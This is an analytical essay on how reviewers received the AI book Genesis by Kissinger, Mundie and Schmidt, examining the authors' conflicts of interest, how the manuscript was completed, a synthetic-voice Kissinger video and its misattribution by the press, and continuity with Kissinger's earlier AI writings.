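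None of these six mentions the authors' warning about the power of AI companies. Nadella's contribution, on the Hachette Book Group page, is the most at odds with it. He says the book's questions are "best answered by placing intelligent tools and technologies in the hands of people", and Microsoft sells such tools.

### What a conflict of interest can show

Few reviewers pressed the point about the authors' industry ties. Smith gave it one sentence and DigFin part of a paragraph. Kirkus Reviews and Reiss named the authors' former companies but drew no conclusion from them. Coleman listed Google among the companies that dominate AI without mentioning that Schmidt used to run it.

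A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Readers can test Schmidt's claim that states fear coming second in AI, regardless of what shares he owns, by looking at what states do. To show that interests had distorted *Genesis*, a critic would need to find an unsound claim that helps the authors' investments. None of these reviewers does, although DigFin's complaint about commercial viability comes close.

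An author's interests matter more when readers have to take the author's word for something or rely on the author to decide what to leave out. *Genesis* requires a good deal of this trust because many of its claims are forecasts with little evidence behind them. Balakrishnan readily trusted the authors because of their experience, but two of them gained that experience at companies that sell AI.

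Bayesian Investor made a similar mistake in the opposite direction. The blogger recommends *Genesis* to people who respect Kissinger's forecasts much more than those of people connected with technology companies. But Mundie and Schmidt, who have such connections, co-wrote the book, so these readers would be getting their forecasts too.

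## How far is it Kissinger's final statement on AI?

In its announcement of 14 August 2024, Little, Brown called *Genesis* "the last book of elder statesman Henry Kissinger" and said it would commemorate the first anniversary of his death. Larry Summers, in an endorsement on the Hachette Book Group page, wrote that Kissinger's final work "may well prove his most prophetic and important". The Washington Times presented the book as a final warning, DigFin titled its review "Kissinger's posthumous AI warning", and Smith called the book his "parting roadmap".

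Smith also wrote that Kissinger's "life ends just as a new form of life begins". Mundie and Schmidt had written almost the same sentence in "In Memoriam", the tribute at the front of the book, so the reading of *Genesis* as a testament came partly from Kissinger's co-authors. Kirkus Reviews called the tribute "worshipful", which is fair. They describe Kissinger in it as the main architect of the effort to save humanity from atomic catastrophe, and say he spent his last days and hours trying to save the world he had helped to build.

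Reiss had a better reason for treating the book as the end of a long line of work. He traced Kissinger's interest in technology and public policy back to his writings on nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Ferguson's foreword describes this history. In *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), Kissinger argued that both sides would lose an all-out nuclear war, and that the United States should prepare for a limited one instead. The strategist Thomas Schelling doubted that anyone could stop a limited war from escalating, and Kissinger later backed away from his argument. In 1968 he wrote a paper for the politician Nelson Rockefeller on how computers could help officials overwhelmed by information in a crisis. After a year in the White House he asked for such a computer, but the CIA refused.

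Kissinger had thought about new technology and war for more than sixty years, and he had changed his mind about an important part of the subject. That change is a reason not to treat his last book as prophecy.

### How the manuscript was finished

Schmidt said in an interview at the Nixon Library in March 2025 that the last chapter was finished in the week before Kissinger died on 29 November 2023. According to Losey, Schmidt also said that Kissinger led the writing and editing. The Washington Times, drawing on the book, reported that Mundie and Schmidt finished the manuscript after Kissinger's death to honour his dying request. In the book, the two men say they were among the last people to speak with him. Reiss wrote that Kissinger died soon after completing the book.

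The first two accounts are compatible, because Kissinger could have finished drafting a chapter while the manuscript still needed revision, and the contents page lists a separate conclusion after the last chapter. Reiss's version is too strong, unless he meant that Kissinger had completed his own share. Losey also overstates the case when he says the book's closing paragraphs represent the last few days of Kissinger's writing, because those paragraphs are in the conclusion and Schmidt's remark was about the last chapter.

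Schmidt, a friend of Kissinger's, was in a position to know, but he was also promoting the book and isn't always exact about Kissinger. He told Fortune (2026) that Kissinger "worked every day well past the age of 100", though Kissinger died about six months after his hundredth birthday.

None of these accounts explains how much Mundie and Schmidt wrote or changed afterwards. They had time to do a lot, since Ferguson dated his foreword July 2024. Eleanor Runde's contribution is also unclear. The title page credits her with a "with", and Smith lists her as the book's editor. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt are named on that page in alphabetical order, so Kissinger's position isn't evidence that he was the main author.

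### Whose views are they?

Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt write as "we", but some readers have tried to separate their views. Coleman says that Kissinger envisions a rules-based order like the nuclear non-proliferation treaties, while Schmidt and Mundie caution that AI is moving too fast for such agreements.

Other evidence doesn't fit this division. Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article, that AI was advancing at a speed that "makes lengthy negotiations impossible". So Kissinger had also expressed the caution that Coleman attributes to Mundie and Schmidt. In Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), Mundie called for a treaty-like agreement on AI. Kissinger and Mundie both seem to have wanted agreements and known how hard they would be to reach.

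Ferguson, who knows Kissinger's prose well as his biographer, credits Mundie and Schmidt with the book's optimism and Kissinger with its warnings. He considers one dark passage in the conclusion unmistakably Kissinger's. In it, frightened countries hold back their own AI and sabotage that of others, while confident ones hide what they have and speed up in secret. Schmidt has also described a difference in temperament. He told students at Princeton University that when he made optimistic remarks, Kissinger replied that "everything you're saying is inconsistent with any historical record".

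But a difference in conversation doesn't show who wrote which sentence. One of Ferguson's examples of the technologists' optimism is the hope that AI could create a new baseline of human wealth. The English text, which Losey quotes, presents that hope as a belief shared by the book's authors, including Kissinger. Losey hears Kissinger in the hopeful closing lines, while Ferguson attributes to him a grim passage from the same short conclusion.

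### The AI-generated Kissinger

On publication day the book's promoters released a video in which Mundie and Schmidt discuss their ideas and an AI-generated voice speaks as Kissinger. In his review, written before the video came out, Smith proposed a similar "Henry bot", a language model trained on Kissinger's papers, emails and diaries to give advice on AI and geopolitics.

In the video, the voice tells the story of King Midas, who regretted wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold. It then asks what the story tells us "about humanity trying to wield a power which they cannot possibly understand", according to Futurism's *Are we doomed?*. Axios (2024), which received the video first, turned this question into a statement and reported it as something "Kissinger warns", without saying that the voice was synthetic.

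The Hill's *Kissinger on AI* did say so once. It then quoted the video with "said Kissinger", "Kissinger added", "Kissinger stated" and "Kissinger concluded", as if reporting a speech. The last quotation is a shortened version of the book's closing lines, which all three authors signed. It also has "may we meet its genesis" where the book has "we may meet its genesis", which turns a possibility into a wish.

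Losey says the voice speaks "Kissinger's own words". That may be true of some lines, but he doesn't give a source for any of them, and none of these four writers explains who wrote the script or whether Kissinger had agreed to the use of his voice. The video also doesn't fit Ferguson's account of who was hopeful about AI and who was worried. The synthetic Kissinger predicts that AI will revolutionise scientific discovery, while Schmidt worries that people could become to AI what dogs are to humans.

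An earlier AI video featuring Kissinger came out while he was alive, so he could object to it. *Eurocentricism and the AI video Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt made*, a blog post from March 2023, describes this 16-minute animation of *The Age of AI*, in which he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher appear as cartoons. A reader who wants his views on AI does better with what he published during his lifetime.

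### Kissinger's earlier writings on AI

Kissinger recalled in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018) that he nearly skipped the conference session that first interested him in AI. The speaker described a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Kissinger came away asking whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who had faced a Spanish culture they couldn't comprehend. *Genesis* makes the same comparison, but with the Aztecs instead of the Incas.

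Kissinger had three main worries in the essay. AI might misread its instructions, as when the chatbot Tay, built to make friendly conversation, became racist. It might change how people think, for example by leading them to treat Go only as a game to win, when they had also played it to learn about life. And it might reach its goals without being able to explain how. The third worry became the fear of unexplained authority in *Genesis*, although the phrases "premodern acceptance" and "Dark Enlightenment", which reviewers quote from the book, aren't in the essay. Kissinger also doubted that engineers could solve the problem by requiring "ethical" results, because people have never agreed on what the word means. The book's idea of diplomatic alignment starts from the same difficulty.

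The continuity from 2018 to 2024 is incomplete, however. The reviewer of *The Age of AI* in Issues in Science and Technology admired the 2018 essay's warning that AI would make mistakes faster than humans, and on a greater scale, but complained that it was "nowhere to be found" in the co-written book. If that is right, Kissinger's co-authors significantly influenced what appeared under his name in 2021, and may have done so again in *Genesis*.

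One large change is in how Kissinger describes AI. In 2018 he said that machines were not thinking but doing "unprecedented memorization and computation", and that people could lose their capacity for thought if they confused the two. In *Genesis* he and his co-authors expect AI to develop a rudimentary self-consciousness and allow that it might one day deserve a kind of dignity. He may simply have changed his mind as the technology improved. Schmidt says that Kissinger first fully understood the power of AI when Dario Amodei let him try one of Anthropic's models, and that Kissinger asked it to design a religion that would spread rapidly. The story may also help explain why AI takes hold most deeply in religion in one of the book's six possible futures.

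*Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* (Bove, 2023) reports that Kissinger wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI as he had to those of nuclear weapons, but called AI a "totally new problem". That October, about six weeks before he died, he and Allison said nuclear history offered the best guidance available, but listed three differences. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of the bomb. Much of AI is invisible to inspectors, who can count warheads. And AI is spreading too quickly for the decades of bargaining that nuclear arms control took.

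They proposed fairly conventional remedies: talks between the American and Chinese presidents, a national commission, safety tests before companies release new models and, in the longer run, an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They rejected pausing AI development, abolishing it, or putting it under the control of a global governmental body. They argued that all three ideas repeated nuclear-era proposals that had failed because they required leading states to give up sovereignty. Their main example was the 1946 American plan, refused by the Soviet Union, to hand atomic weapons to an international authority.

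*Genesis* is bolder, because its supranational licensing body is closer to the plan of 1946 than to inspection. Kissinger and Allison's objection to giving up sovereignty applies directly to such a body. Kissinger may still have thought the idea worth discussing, or his co-authors may have wanted it included.

The claim that only AI can manage some of the dangers of AI is also new, and appears in neither the essay nor the article. In 2018, after pointing out that people can't agree on what "ethical" means, Kissinger asked whether AI should "therefore become their arbiter", and he clearly didn't expect the answer to be yes. Schmidt says that Kissinger enjoyed the board game Diplomacy and found that AI systems could play it as well as he could, which may have made him readier to trust a machine with real diplomacy. But a Diplomacy player pursues its own side's interest, and the book's argument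 depends on an impartial AI.

*Genesis* is a reliable guide to Kissinger's worries at the end of his life, since he had published most of them before. It is a less reliable guide to what he wanted done, including whether he supported a licensing body or an AI peacekeeper, because other people finished the manuscript.

### The effect of his name

The blogger Bayesian Investor thought the book mattered largely because of Kissinger's reputation. "Genesis" refers to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers known for warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, without criticising either. Bayesian Investor expected these references, combined with Kissinger's standing, to make some political and military leaders take the risks more seriously. That is plausible, but none of the reviewers names a leader whose mind the book changed.

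The references also count against Schmidt's claim to the Nixon Foundation (2025) audience that until Kissinger entered the field "none of us were talking about" AI's effect on governance, society and identity. This might be true of Schmidt's own circle, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been writing about these subjects for years before 2018.

Kissinger's name also made some readers less critical. DigFin's reviewer wrote that the "heavyweight nature" of the authorship assured a careful approach. The New York Journal of Books reviewer listed the book's reverence among its biggest limitations, and said that deference to Kissinger's legacy "sometimes blunts critical interrogation". The endorsements have the same weakness. One is by Allison, and the publisher's page doesn't mention that he and Kissinger had written together on the same subject a year earlier.

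Other commentators thought Kissinger's record in office disqualified him as a guide. Futurism's report on the video called him a "Nobel peace laureate and war criminal" and mocked the idea of taking policy advice from him after his death. In 2023, Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt and Henry Kissinger* had introduced his warnings by noting that many people regard him as an unprosecuted war criminal. Rolling Stone's 2023 obituary of Kissinger cites the historian Greg Grandin's estimate that his actions between 1969 and 1976 meant the deaths of three to four million people. The figure includes killings by other governments that Grandin says Kissinger condoned, such as Indonesia's in East Timor. Ferguson says in the foreword that Kissinger didn't deserve his reputation as a warmonger, but The Nation's *The Many Manipulations of Henry Kissinger* had already called Ferguson's biography blind to Kissinger's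 "recklessness and treachery".

Boing Boing (2018) made the most developed case against Kissinger, in response to the Atlantic essay. The writer found his ideas about AI poorly argued and years out of date, and cited Chile, Bangladesh and the secret bombing of Indochina. The writer also argued that Kissinger, who had believed that a few clever men in secret rooms should decide who lived and died, was now alarmed that programmers could wreck people's lives without answering to anyone.

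Kissinger's record is relevant to what *Genesis* recommends on values and security, because a reader can fairly ask how he used unaccountable power when he had it. It doesn't affect whether an AI can explain its reasoning, or whether states will race to build one. Losey says he has mixed feelings about Kissinger because of Vietnam, but that Schmidt's videos persuaded him to try the book. Kirkus Reviews, Reiss and Coleman don't mention Vietnam, Cambodia or Chile.
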